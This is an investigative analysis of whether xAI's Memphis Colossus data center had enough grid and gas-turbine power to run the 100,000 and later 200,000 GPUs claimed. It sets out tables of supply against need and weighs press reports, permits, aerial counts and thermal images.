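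Epoch AI's next entry, 22 days later, is for the full 100,000 GPUs. Musk announced that day that the cluster was online, so the jump probably follows his announcement and may not show when xAI switched on each hall. In late August, some of the trade press still described the full cluster as a plan. Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk's xAI data center adding to Memphis air quality problems*, a report on SELC's letter, said that according to Musk the site would "eventually" house up to 100,000 H100s.

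### Supply against need

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 120 to 200 MW at 1.2 to 2.0 kW per GPU. The ledger uses the utility's figures for grid power and nameplate ratings for the generators and turbines, except in its last row.

| Date and assumption | Grid | On-site generation | Total | GPUs that could run at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July, with the 14 small units | 8 MW | 35 MW | 43 MW | 21,500 to 36,000 |
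| 22 July, if all 18 units were already running | 8 MW | 99 MW | 107 MW | 53,500 to 89,000 |
| Early August, with the 14 small units | 50 MW | 35 MW | 85 MW | 42,500 to 71,000 |
| 26 August, all 18 units | 50 MW | 99 MW | 149 MW | 74,500 to 124,000 |
| 26 August, one large turbine in reserve and the rest losing 10% to heat | 50 MW | 75 MW | 125 MW | 62,000 to 104,000 |

On 22 July the known supply was 77 MW short of the lowest plausible need. Even if all four large turbines had been running and Patel had overlooked them, the site would still have been 13 MW short. That estimate of need also assumes that batteries absorb short peaks in demand. The only batteries in MLGW's fact sheet were a bank of more than 50 MW that the utility was negotiating to install in its own system to help all its customers.

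If xAI had capped its chips at 500 watts, each GPU would have needed about 1.0 kW, and 107 MW would have just covered 100,000 of them. That assumes the turbines delivered their full ratings in a Memphis July. If hot weather cut their output by 10%, the total would fall to 97 MW, which is too little even with the cap. Running all 100,000 would have required a power source that neither Patel nor SELC found.

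By late August, the site could have powered 100,000 GPUs, even with one large turbine in reserve, if xAI ran it efficiently enough to keep power use per GPU near the low value. The power supply had more than tripled in five weeks, so a check that refutes the July claim can't be used against a claim made in September.

Read literally, Musk's July post could be true, because 43 MW was enough to start training on part of the cluster. The verdicts below apply to the stronger claim that many readers took from the post, that all 100,000 GPUs were already in use.

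| State of the 100,000 GPUs on 22 July 2024 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Probably true | A source close to xAI said that all of them had arrived |
| Installed | Probably false | A week earlier, workers still had to put them into racks |
| Supplied with power | False on all known supply | The site had about 43 MW and needed at least 120 MW |
| Running at the same time as all the others | False on all known supply | The same shortfall rules it out |
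| Working on one training job | False on all known supply | All of them would have had to run at once |

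## September to December 2024: were all 100,000 GPUs running?

Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that the 100,000-GPU cluster was online. Within days, The Information, a technology news site, reported that two people with direct knowledge of xAI's chip order and the site's power capacity believed fewer than half of the chips were running, largely because of limits on power or networking equipment.

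Semafor, another news outlet, also wrote on 6 September that the power demand alone probably made it impossible to use all 100,000. But its article *Musk’s new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* (2024), published on Friday 27 September, cited people with knowledge of the matter who said that earlier that week xAI had brought all 100,000 chips online at the same time. That would have been about three weeks after Musk's post. Epoch AI, however, dates the full 100,000 to 2 September.

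These accounts can all be true if "online" had one of its weaker meanings. On 2 September the network might have been up, with some servers working in every hall but fewer than 50,000 GPUs computing. xAI could then have fixed the remaining problems over the next three weeks and run everything together for the first time around 24 September. The accounts conflict only if Musk meant, or Epoch AI means, that all the chips were already computing on 2 September. Epoch AI's date probably follows Musk's post, so it isn't independent evidence for that reading. Epoch AI says its date for the next milestone, in February 2025, is roughly the one Musk gave.

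### What each source could know

A company's chip order shows how many GPUs it bought and perhaps when they arrived, and the site's power capacity limits how many could run. Neither shows how many were running, and the word "believed" suggests that The Information's sources were estimating.

Their estimate is easy to reproduce from the grid supply alone. The 50 MW that MLGW had provided since August could run 25,000 to 42,000 GPUs at 1.2 to 2.0 kW each, fewer than half of the 100,000. If the sources reasoned this way, they left out the generators, as Patel first did in July. With the 14 small generators, the supply was 85 MW, and power would have kept the site below 50,000 GPUs only if each GPU needed more than 1.7 kW. With all 18 units that the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) counted in August, the supply was 149 MW. The same limit would then require about 3 kW per GPU, far above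 the highest reasonable value.

If fewer than half the chips were running in early September, either some of the turbines weren't delivering power or the network was the obstacle. SELC's count could include idle turbines, because satellite images show that a turbine is present but not how much power it is producing.

The network was a plausible obstacle. The Information also wrote, in a passage that Semafor quoted, that Musk might be overstating how many GPUs were operating "in a single cluster", and that no other company had managed to link 100,000. The doubt is about whether the chips could share one training job. Even if they couldn't, all 100,000 could have been running separate jobs. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence about xAI, because xAI was trying to be first.

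Nvidia later took credit for solving the problem. In *NVIDIA Ethernet Networking Accelerates World's Largest AI Supercomputer, Built by xAI*, the TechPowerUp editor AleksandarK reposted Nvidia's announcement that Colossus, "comprising 100,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs", had reached that size by using its Spectrum-X Ethernet. Nvidia knew what it had sold to xAI, but it also had an interest in advertising the result. The quoted figure is the number of GPUs installed, which doesn't establish that all of them were running.

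Only Semafor's sources directly addressed whether the GPUs were all running at the same time. To know this, they would have needed access to the cluster's monitoring systems or to someone who had it, so they were probably close to xAI and had a reason to rebut The Information. On the other hand, Semafor was reversing doubts it had published three weeks earlier, and the new claim included a specific number of chips and a specific week.

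Even so, the claim that all the chips were brought online together could describe an hour's test or the start of months of steady training. Semafor wrote that this allowed xAI to train a model with more computing power than any other known one, but also noted that a company can train several models and combine them afterwards. Tom's Hardware dated the start of training on the full 100,000 to mid-October, which would fit a gap of a few weeks between running the chips together and using them for one job, but the outlet's dates were inconsistent.

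Musk could have settled the question by saying how many GPUs were running. He and xAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment after the September post, and he did not immediately respond to Semafor either.

### A rival's flight over the site

That autumn, a propeller plane made several passes over the Memphis building while its passengers took photographs and videos. They worked for a competing data center company, according to The Information, which viewed photographs and spoke to someone with direct knowledge of the flight. The passengers noted the many gas turbines Musk had trucked in and looked for clues about how xAI was cooling its servers.

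Heat is in some ways a better clue than turbines, which show only how much power a site might have. Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to move out of the building. If the cooling equipment for all four halls was under heavy load, the servers inside probably were too. But a flight can only show the load on that day, and telling a busy cooling unit from an idle one takes a thermal camera or a good view of the fans.

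Competitors took the cluster seriously. In a newsletter published the same day as its report on the flight, The Information listed the flight among the tactics of AI developers scrambling to keep up with xAI, and said the flight's aim was to study how the site was "developed and powered". The Information had reported in September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told some Microsoft executives he was concerned that xAI could soon have more computing power than OpenAI.

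The flight suggests that at least one rival thought public information was not enough to explain how the site worked. None of this shows whether the rivals believed the figure of 100,000, because a company that wanted to copy xAI's methods would take the same photographs as one that suspected Musk of exaggerating.

### The filmed tour

On the filmed tour that Supermicro sponsored that autumn, Kennedy saw racks of 64 GPUs each, arranged in groups of eight racks, or 512 GPUs. At that density, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,560 racks, or roughly 49 groups in each of the four halls. Nobody could count that many in an edited film, and Kennedy said he had blurred some things and been deliberately vague about others, so his total of "around 100,000" probably came from his hosts. The film is still strong evidence that xAI had installed a very large number of GPUs, with their cooling and network cables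 in place.

Kennedy had also visited earlier, while crews were still building the cluster, and mentions meeting some of the cabling workers in August. He saw teams moving huge power cables into position and watched the cooling units on the backs of the racks change color as the racks came on. This fits with xAI bringing the halls into use in sequence over several weeks.

However, a lit rack is not necessarily computing. All the GPU servers could have been switched on for a visitor but left idle, drawing only about 23 MW. Kennedy found some running training jobs, but he could check only the ones he approached.

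His best evidence about GPU use is the Tesla Megapack batteries he saw outside the building. He reported that xAI's team had installed them because power swings lasting milliseconds were stressing the system. Synchronized training causes such swings, so xAI must already have been running large jobs. One hall's worth of GPUs would have been enough to cause them, judging by the swings Meta's engineers saw in a cluster of about that size. The Megapacks also satisfy one of the assumptions behind the low value of 1.2 kW per GPU, that batteries absorb the peaks.

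### TVA's approval of 150 MW

On 7 November, the TVA (2024) board agreed to supply the site with up to 150 MW. In its list of resolutions, TVA calls this a "firm power arrangement" of more than 100 MW with CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate. The 150 MW limit covered the site's whole grid supply, so the agreement would add 100 MW to the existing 50 MW. Critics and journalists often called it an additional 150 MW, as did a community leader quoted in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *TVA dismisses community concerns, approves power agreement for controversial xAI facility* (2024).

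MLGW had urged the board in August to require a demand response contract. Under the terms described by TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, xAI had committed to installing Megapacks and to showing, "when the facility is complete", that it could cut its load within 30 minutes of a request from TVA (Saad, 2024, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*). TVA officials told the Memphis Flyer that xAI had "met or exceeded" MLGW's conditions on energy storage, recycled water and community benefits.

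Cuts of this kind would come in winter as well as on hot afternoons. TVA's demand reached its record of 34,577 MW at 8 a.m. on a January day during a winter storm, about 3,500 MW above its 2024 summer peak. However, gas turbines produce more power in cold weather.

After the vote, the grid could still supply at most 50 MW for the rest of 2024 because the necessary wires and transformers were not yet in place. E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’* called the vote the last major regulatory hurdle. Fortune (2025) reported that in January, MLGW's chief executive told the city council that the utility was still working on the first 150 MW. According to an MLGW update (2025), the site could receive the full 150 MW by early May 2025.

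### Did the GPUs have to wait for the vote?

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked* said in its headline that the approval enabled all 100,000 GPUs to run concurrently. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s xAI supercomputer gets 150MW power boost* repeated the inference and added that there had not been enough power to do this before. Their account contradicts Semafor's September report.

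The first problem with the inference is timing. If the GPUs needed 150 MW from the grid before they could all run together, they had to wait for the substation in 2025, so the November vote did not allow them all to run in 2024.

Tom's Hardware mentioned Musk's portable generators but also left out their output when it compared the 50 MW from the grid with the cluster's whole requirement. With the 18 turbines in SELC's August letter, the site already had 149 MW on paper, one megawatt less than the 150 MW that supposedly made the difference. On the day of the vote, West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer* described the computer as already online and running on temporary gas turbines.

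By Tom's Hardware's figures, the approved supply of 150 MW was slightly less than the 155 MW needed to run all 100,000 GPUs.

The press reading has some merit. Utility power is more dependable than rented turbines, and an operator that kept one large turbine in reserve would have had 133 MW available. The approval would therefore give xAI a more secure supply, and room to grow if the turbines stayed. SELC pointed out that xAI had not committed to stop running them once it had the extra grid power.

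On the day of the vote, E&E News wrote that Colossus "currently" had an energy demand equal to that of about 100,000 homes. This was probably a restatement of xAI's 150 MW request, since SELC used almost the same comparison for that request. A measurement of actual use at that level would have been good evidence that the whole cluster was running. Household comparisons are also a poor basis for that conclusion because the conversion varies. In August SELC equated 100 MW with 50,000 homes, or 2 kW per home, but its November figure came to at most 1.5 kW per home.

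### The autumn ledger

SELC's August letter gives the best public count of the turbines for these months. In November, SELC said that xAI had been running turbines without permits but gave no new number. Three turbines had appeared idle in August. Starting them in September would have added about 7.5 MW if they were small units or 48 MW if they were large ones. That could help explain why the cluster was short of power at the start of September but not at the end, although nobody has reported when the three turbines started or how big they were.

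All 100,000 GPUs need 120 to 200 MW. The on-site figures are nameplate ratings.

| Supply, September to December 2024 | Grid | On-site generation | Total | GPUs that could run at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid alone | 50 MW | none | 50 MW | 25,000 to 42,000 |
| Only the 14 small units running | 50 MW | 35 MW | 85 MW | 42,500 to 71,000 |
| All 18 units, one large turbine in reserve | 50 MW | 83 MW | 133 MW | 66,500 to 111,000 |
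| All 18 units running | 50 MW | 99 MW | 149 MW | 74,500 to 124,000 |
| Three more units running, if small | 50 MW | 107 MW | 157 MW | 78,000 to 130,000 |
| Three more units running, if large | 50 MW | 147 MW | 197 MW | 98,500 to 164,000 |

Measurements of H100 servers make the middle of the table more favorable to xAI than the full range suggests. At the average server draw used for the low value of 1.2 kW, even a site with a PUE of 1.4 needs just under 1.5 kW per GPU. With all 18 units at their full rating, the site had 1.49 kW for each of 100,000 GPUs. With one large turbine in reserve, it had 1.33 kW, so the PUE would have had to be below about 1.27, which is plausible with direct liquid cooling. The margin would have been smaller in hot weather in early September and larger in the cooler months.

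The capacity figures show that Semafor was too quick to call the claim nearly impossible on 6 September, and that its sources could have been right on the 27th. But the figures are equally compatible with half the GPUs waiting for a working network, so they can't settle the dispute on their own. Given the sources' evidence and the power supply, it is more likely than not that all 100,000 ran at the same time at some point in late September or October. It is much more doubtful that they had done so by 2 September. Whether they all worked on one training job depends on the network.

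Meter readings would have been far more informative. If all 100,000 GPUs were training, the site would have used roughly 120 to 145 MW on average. With half of them training and the rest idle, it would have used about 75 to 90 MW. These ranges don't overlap, so even a rough reading could have distinguished the two cases. The grid meter would have covered at most 50 MW of the total, but the rest could have been estimated from gas use. By SELC's estimates, the 18 units would burn about 970 million British thermal units of gas an hour at full output, and an hourly gas record would have shown how close they came to that rate.

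## December 2024 to May 2025: 35 turbines and the claim of 200,000 GPUs

The 200,000 GPUs that xAI claimed in February 2025 needed far more electricity than the Memphis grid could deliver. Epoch AI puts their IT power at 278 MW, which cooling and losses would raise to between 317 and 389 MW. Even at a low estimate of 1.2 kW per GPU, the site needed 240 MW. MLGW could supply only 50 MW both in early December, when xAI's 92-day doubling would have ended, and in February, the date xAI's own timeline gives for the doubling.

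Turbines therefore had to supply at least 190 MW. The latest public count, from August 2024, was 18 units rated at about 99 MW in total. With the grid, that made 149 MW, 91 MW less than the lowest plausible need. Anyone who checked the claim in February against that count, by then six months old, would have rejected it.

### MLGW's warning

On 7 January 2025, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, warned the city council that xAI's next expansion might be impossible without new infrastructure. xAI had announced a month earlier that it was working toward 1 million GPUs. At the low value, that many H100s would need 1,200 MW, eight times the supply TVA had approved. "It is a physics problem, not a political problem," McGowen said (Mathews, 2025, *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty*). xAI had given MLGW no formal details of the expansion, including its location.

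McGowen's remarks about xAI's existing requests matter more for the claim of 200,000 GPUs. xAI was still waiting for the first 150 MW, which depended on a substation it was paying for. It had also requested a second 150 MW, and MLGW was still reviewing whether it could provide it. McGowen said it was uncertain "when or if that load will come online". The two requests total 300 MW, or 1.5 kW for each of 200,000 GPUs. That is roughly enough grid power for the doubled cluster, but xAI had received only a sixth of it.

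Mathews wrote that the site had 100,000 GPUs and was not yet fully online, a month after the doubling should have ended according to the 92-day count. In April, Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines* still put the total at around 100,000, with a target of 200,000. Neither outlet had counted the chips, and both may have been repeating figures from 2024, so their reports are only weak evidence against xAI's claim.

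At the launch of Grok 3 in February, Musk said the power came from "trailer after trailer of generators" on one side of the building, which were there until utility power arrived. He did not say how many trailers there were. *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* (Wittenberg, 2025), a long report on the turbines, quotes the remark.

### The application for 15 turbines

In January, xAI applied to the Shelby County Health Department for an air permit covering 15 turbines of 16 MW each, or 240 MW in all. Hardiman reported in *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution* that the plan became public when the Daily Memphian obtained the application. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which opposed the permit, put the total at nearly 250 MW and objected that xAI wanted to run the turbines 24 hours a day, all year. Asking for permission to run the turbines continuously means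 that xAI wanted more than an emergency supply, but it doesn't show that the company planned to run them that way.

The application was a poor guide to which turbines were on the site. In late April, xAI's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, said that xAI would keep only seven of the turbines already there and bring in another eight. The application therefore included eight turbines, totaling 128 MW, that had not arrived, and it omitted 28 temporary turbines because xAI didn't intend to keep them.

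News reports mixed up the two groups. Data Center Dynamics wrote that xAI had permission to operate 15 turbines, when xAI had only applied for permission. Wittenberg gave the output of the 15 as 420 MW, which is close to the capacity of the entire fleet and about 180 MW too high for the 15 alone.

### From 35 turbines to 422 MW

At the end of March, environmental groups flew over the site and photographed 35 turbines. SELC obtained the pictures with help from SouthWings, a nonprofit that arranges flights for conservation groups, and SELC's coalition reported the finding to the health department in early April. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* put the turbines' combined capacity at 422 MW, almost the same as TVA's 425 MW gas plant in nearby Brownsville.

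The count of 35 turbines is well supported. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, a supporter of the project, publicly accepted the number, and Lynn's figures of seven permanent and 28 temporary turbines add up to it. The dispute was about how many were running.

The 422 MW figure needs more care because it depends on identifying each turbine's model. In August SELC had matched the large turbines to a manufacturer's data sheet, and in 2025 it again used manufacturers' specifications to estimate the site's pollution. The new total also appears to be a sum of manufacturers' ratings, which would make it nameplate capacity. It averages 12 MW per turbine. If all 35 had been 16 MW turbines, the total would have been 560 MW, so some must have been smaller. Wittenberg's report also distinguishes the model xAI wanted to keep from others on the site that emitted more nitrogen oxides.

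If all 18 turbines from August were still there, with a combined 99 MW, the 17 added since would have to supply the other 323 MW of the new total. That averages 19 MW each, more than the turbines in the permit application. Either xAI had replaced some of the small units with larger ones, or it had brought in several turbines bigger than 16 MW. SELC's ratings may also be wrong, since in August it was unsure which model the small units were.

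At the low value for power per GPU, such errors would have to be very large to change the result. With 50 MW from the grid, 200,000 GPUs needed 190 MW from turbines, less than half of the 422 MW. At the high value of 2.0 kW per GPU, they needed 350 MW, so the site would fall short if the 422 MW figure were about 20% too high.

SELC estimated that the turbines emitted between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It calculated this from the manufacturers' specifications, not from stack measurements. The estimate can't serve as a second check, because converting the tons back to megawatts would only recover SELC's own assumptions.

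### What the thermal images show

Days after the count became public, Young said he had been in contact with xAI. "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," he told a public forum, adding that xAI was storing the others on the site. Kerr (2025) quoted him in *USA*, a report that first ran in the Guardian.

SELC then sent a plane with thermal cameras. The images, from late April, show 33 turbines giving off significant heat. Kerr's report described them as "likely in use", which is a fair reading. By SELC's August figures, a 16 MW turbine at full output burns about 155 million British thermal units of gas an hour, equivalent to 45 MW of heat. It turns about a third of that into electricity and sends most of the rest out with its exhaust, so it is easy to distinguish from a turbine in storage on a thermal camera.

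A thermal image shows that a turbine is hot, but not how much electricity it is generating. A turbine can look hot while idling with its generator supplying nothing, or while running at half its rating. One that had stopped shortly before the plane passed would still be warm. Each image also records only a single moment.

The camera images also don't show what was using the power. It might have been GPUs, cooling equipment or charging batteries. xAI was probably not selling the electricity, because about a week later the local business association said the company was still "exploring ways to provide energy to the grid". If so, the output must have gone to the data center, where nothing other than the GPUs could have used hundreds of megawatts for long.

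If the site was in the same state on both days, the images contradict the mayor's account, because a turbine in storage would be cold. Wittenberg reported his claim slightly differently, as being that the other turbines were for backup. A backup turbine might be hot if it were idling to take over quickly, but xAI would then have been keeping 18 turbines hot to back up 15, which is hard to believe of an operator short of power. xAI may also have switched on more turbines after he spoke.

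### Replies from xAI and the county

xAI did not answer the Guardian's questions about the thermal images, and neither did the mayor or the health department. Its fullest defense came from Lynn, in a webinar that the Greater Memphis Chamber hosted in late April. The host introduced him as an expert on environmental compliance, and he did not mention that he worked for xAI. He repeated the previous summer's argument that temporary turbines could stay for 364 days without a permit, and said that xAI would move the 28 temporary ones out "slowly" as it finished two substations.

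The county held a public hearing on 25 April, after its board urged the health department to delay its decision until residents could speak. Brent Mayo, an xAI executive, read a statement there. According to ProPublica, this was the community's only chance to hear from the company in person. Mayo promised that pollution controls would make xAI "the lowest-emitting facility in the country", but the company was waiting for its permit before installing them.

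The health department had relied on the same exemption since the previous August and said that the EPA agreed. But in November 2024, an EPA official told the department that the EPA needed more specific information about the turbines and expected them to stop running within a few months. The department's director said at the April hearing that her office had learned of the turbines only when SELC asked for a copy of the permit. The department therefore had no inventory of its own to compare with SELC's.

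In June, SELC, representing the civil rights group NAACP, gave notice that it intended to sue. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to an SELC attorney, the 364 days had run out by then even if the exemption applied. xAI replied that it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously. Neither xAI nor the county published a capacity lower than 422 MW or a record of the turbines' output in any of these exchanges.

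### The April ledger

At the end of April, 200,000 H100-class GPUs needed 240 to 400 MW. The ledger lists 50 MW of grid power. Data Center Dynamics wrote that the grid connection had risen to 150 MW in November, but TVA only voted on the increase that month. In Epoch AI's satellite image of 6 March, the substation was almost connected.

| Turbines running, late April 2025 | Grid | Turbines | Total | GPUs that could run at once |
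|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 MW | none | 50 MW | 25,000 to 42,000 |
| 15 of average size | 50 MW | 181 MW | 231 MW | 115,500 to 192,500 |
| 15 of 16 MW each | 50 MW | 240 MW | 290 MW | 145,000 to 242,000 |
| 33, at half their rating | 50 MW | 199 MW | 249 MW | 124,500 to 207,500 |
| 33, at their full rating | 50 MW | 398 MW | 448 MW | 224,000 to 373,000 |
| 35, with one 16 MW unit in reserve and the rest losing 10% to heat | 50 MW | 365 MW | 415 MW | 207,500 to 346,000 |
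| 35, at their full rating | 50 MW | 422 MW | 472 MW | 236,000 to 393,000 |

If SELC's ratings are right, the site had enough equipment to power 200,000 GPUs even at 2.0 kW each, with one turbine in reserve. This margin was larger than for any earlier claim about Colossus. In July 2024, the known supply covered barely a third of the lowest estimate of the power needed.

It is less certain whether the turbines were producing that much power. To supply 200,000 GPUs, the 33 hot turbines would have had to run at about 48% of their combined rating at the low value and 88% at the high one. Both levels are realistic for a gas turbine, and the camera can't distinguish between them.

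### "Phase I" and the announcement of 1 May

The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) states that the new substation went into service on 1 May 2025 and that xAI had reached "full operational capability for Phase I" of two phases. The site was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had 150 MW of Megapacks for outages and demand response events. Over the next two months, xAI would remove the turbines that had powered the Phase I GPUs. About half of the operating turbines would stay to power "Phase II GPUs" until another substation was ready in the fall, and would then serve as backup.

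The Chamber did not say how many GPUs were in either phase. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* (2025) and BigDATAwire both gave a number in their headlines, so readers could easily conclude that Phase I included all 200,000 GPUs.

That can't be right if Phase I was to run on the grid, because 150 MW is only 750 watts for each of 200,000 GPUs. Divided among 100,000 GPUs, it is 1,500 watts each, which is a realistic figure for the whole site. Most likely, Phase I was the first 100,000 GPUs and Phase II was the 100,000 that xAI had added since. "Full operational capability" would then mean that the first 100,000 had their permanent power supply, while the rest still depended on turbines.

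The body of the Tom's Hardware article fits this reading better than its headline does. It reported that the first phase could now run entirely on TVA power, that turbines would power the second phase, and that the next substation would bring the site's grid supply to 300 MW. The Megapacks don't change the result, because they have to recharge from the same supply.

The substations are also easy to double count because sources number them differently. The Chamber called substation number 22 the second, but it is the third in Epoch AI's timeline, which also counts the old substation that served the factory. In May, number 22 was still under construction, and the TVA board had not approved the power for it. Wittenberg reported that the board could not approve anything because President Trump had fired two of its members. Some of the turbines were likely to be needed for months.

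### The ledger after 1 May

With 150 MW from the grid, 200,000 GPUs still needed 90 to 250 MW from turbines, depending on the power used per GPU. At 1.55 kW per GPU, the middle of the range, they needed 160 MW. Supplying 90 to 250 MW would take eight to 21 average turbines from the April fleet, and 160 MW would take about 13, if all of them ran at their full rating.

| Turbines running, just after 1 May 2025 | Grid | Turbines | Total | GPUs that could run at once |
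|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 MW | none | 150 MW | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| Half of 15 units of 16 MW each | 150 MW | 120 MW | 270 MW | 135,000 to 225,000 |
| Half of the 33 hot units, losing 10% to heat | 150 MW | 179 MW | 329 MW | 164,500 to 274,000 |
| Half of the 33 hot units | 150 MW | 199 MW | 349 MW | 174,500 to 291,000 |
| All 33 hot units | 150 MW | 398 MW | 548 MW | 274,000 to 457,000 |

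The last row is an upper limit for the first days of May, before xAI had removed any turbines. The two rows above it describe the arrangement the Chamber announced, which leaves enough power for 200,000 GPUs at about 1.65 to 1.75 kW each. xAI could therefore have removed half the turbines and still run the full cluster, provided it kept the other half running.

Turbines were still running two weeks later. Footage that the environmental group Oil Field Witness took on 13 May shows large plumes rising from them, according to Gas Outlook's *xAI data centre emits plumes of pollution, new video shows*. A retired Texas regulator reviewed the video and agreed that the emissions were significant. The footage is consistent with the Chamber's statement, which allowed two months for the removal and said that half the turbines would stay. It doesn't show how much power the turbines were producing. The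 camera picked up a lot of unburned methane, which may point to machines running below full power, since turbines tend to burn gas less completely at low load.

The Chamber's statement also allows a rough estimate of the site's power use that doesn't rely on any turbine's rating. The new substation added 100 MW to the grid supply. If that replaced half of what the turbines had been producing, they had been producing about 200 MW, and the site had been using about 250 MW in all. If "about half" means anywhere from 40% to 60%, the site had been using between 217 and 300 MW. The estimate assumes that xAI used its whole grid allocation before and after the change, that the load stayed the same and that each turbine produced the same amount of power.

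A load of 250 MW would be enough for 200,000 working GPUs at 1.25 kW each, near the efficient end of the range. It would more easily support 150,000 GPUs, at 1.67 kW each.

### Jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs

On 17 February, xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", according to Epoch AI. At 1.2 to 2.0 kW each, 150,000 GPUs need 180 to 300 MW, less than all 200,000 would need if they were running. If the other 50,000 were installed but idle, their servers would add only about 12 MW before cooling.

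The August fleet could not have supported even this. Together with the grid, it provided 149 MW, which was 31 MW short of the need at the low value. Two more 16 MW turbines would have closed that gap. Nobody published a count between August and the end of March, by which time 17 more turbines had appeared, so their arrival dates are unknown. But Musk's remark about the trailers, made at the launch of Grok 3 in the same month as the report of 150,000 GPUs, suggests that many of the 17 were already there.

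The February figure is therefore plausible, although the photographs that support it are from a few weeks later. The evidence for December is much weaker. To run 200,000 GPUs by then, xAI would have needed at least 190 MW of turbines, nearly twice what SELC had counted in August, and no image or document from that month shows them on the site. By late April, xAI had enough equipment to run that many. The estimate of 250 MW suggests that well over 100,000 GPUs were working then, but it isn't enough to tell whether the number was closer to 150,000 or 200,000.

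### Evidence from xAI's opponents

SELC and its allies wanted to show that xAI was running a power plant without a permit, and had no wish to help Musk advertise his cluster. Yet their flights produced the best outside support for the company's claim of 200,000 GPUs, because they showed that the power supply, previously thought too small for that many chips, was large enough.

They had a reason to find as many turbines as possible, so it is useful that the mayor and xAI's consultant agreed on 35, though both would have preferred a smaller number. xAI wanted credit for a very large cluster, while its supporters played down the machinery needed to power it. If Young was right that only 15 turbines were on, and those were of average size, the site had 231 MW and could not have run all 200,000 GPUs even at the low value.

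## May 2025 to February 2026: permits, substations and cooling

In summer 2025, xAI removed most of its temporary turbines from Colossus 1 while the number of GPUs it claimed there rose from 200,000 to 230,000. Whether the site could run all of them then depended on a smaller set of permanent turbines and a substation that xAI was still building.

### The permit for 15 turbines

On 2 July 2025, the Shelby County Health Department gave CTC Property, the xAI affiliate that holds the site's power contract, a permit to build and run 15 Solar SMT-130 gas turbines. The turbines can generate up to 247 MW in total, or about 16.5 MW each, according to the news report *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*. Belanger (2025) reported in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* that the permit expires on 2 January 2027.

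The permit allows the turbines to emit up to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides in any 12-month period. They must have selective catalytic reduction, which breaks down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, the Tri-State Defender reported. *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, adds that xAI must report twice a year, keep monitoring records for five years and stay within a yearly limit on startups and shutdowns.

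The Greater Memphis Chamber described the turbines as a "secondary emergency backup power source", but the emission limit allows much more than emergency use. Running all 15 at full output for a year would produce about 2.2 million megawatt-hours, so the 87-ton limit allows 0.08 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. SELC's estimate for the 35 temporary turbines works out to 0.65 to 1.1 pounds. If the catalytic systems remove about 90% of the pollution, which is normal for this technology, the 15 turbines can run nonstop within the limit. Earthjustice, an environmental law group opposed to xAI, wrote in a legal notice that the permitted turbines and TVA were both powering the site by the end of that summer.

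A permit establishes which turbines may run, not which are installed or running. The day before the health department issued this one, a satellite image showed at least 24 turbines on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's (SELC) *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). Yet some of the 15 permitted turbines had not arrived. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an annotated digest of the permit and court files, lists only 11 SMT-130s that day, and SELC said eight of that model were already operating.

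Later counts all put the number of turbines at 12. SemiAnalysis gave that number in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway to Elon Musk's 1-gigawatt*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found 12 in an image from 19 October, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of both Memphis sites, found 12 in an image from May 2026. Twelve turbines have a nameplate capacity of 198 MW. Treating the permit as an inventory would overstate xAI's on-site generation by a quarter.

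The permit could eventually provide better evidence of how much the turbines ran, because xAI must record their emissions monthly. But according to the digest, the permit does not require continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides, unlike the county's draft permit for a nearby TVA gas plant. Continuous readings would show when each turbine was running, whereas a monthly total gives an average at best.

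### SELC's appeal

SELC appealed to the county's Air Pollution Control Board on 16 July, on behalf of the NAACP (2025) and the Memphis group Young, Gifted & Green. It challenged the permit and a letter in which the health department classed temporary turbines of any size as "nonroad engines", which need no local permit. According to the appeal, as quoted by Tennessee Lookout (2025), this classification would let companies "install and operate any number of new polluting turbines" without notifying anyone. If so, the permit did not cap the site's power supply, and outsiders still needed images to count the turbines.

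SELC also argued that the health department had reviewed the permit under the wrong rules. The site already had at least 11 turbines that the permit did not cover, and SELC calculated that they could emit 560 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice the threshold for a major source of pollution.

The board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one on 15 December, after a seven-hour hearing. The Tri-State Defender reported that the removal of the temporary turbines counted in xAI's favor. SELC's lawyers complained that the board had not considered the law on its merits. A month later the EPA stated in a new rule that it regulates even portable combustion turbines as stationary sources, according to a letter to Musk from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026). The Democrats also wrote that xAI added turbines at Colossus 1 "between June 2025 and March 2026" until there were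 35. Those dates are almost certainly a year too late, because the aerial photographs of the 35 turbines were taken in March 2025.

### Turbine counts that change earlier results

The appeal included turbine counts by model, made from satellite images, for four dates between June 2024 and July 2025. The digest reproduces them.

| Date of count | Turbines | Stated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | 16 | 106 MW |
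| 24 November 2024 | 27 | 413 MW |
| 26 February 2025 | 34 | over 420 MW |
| 1 July 2025 | 26 | 387 MW |

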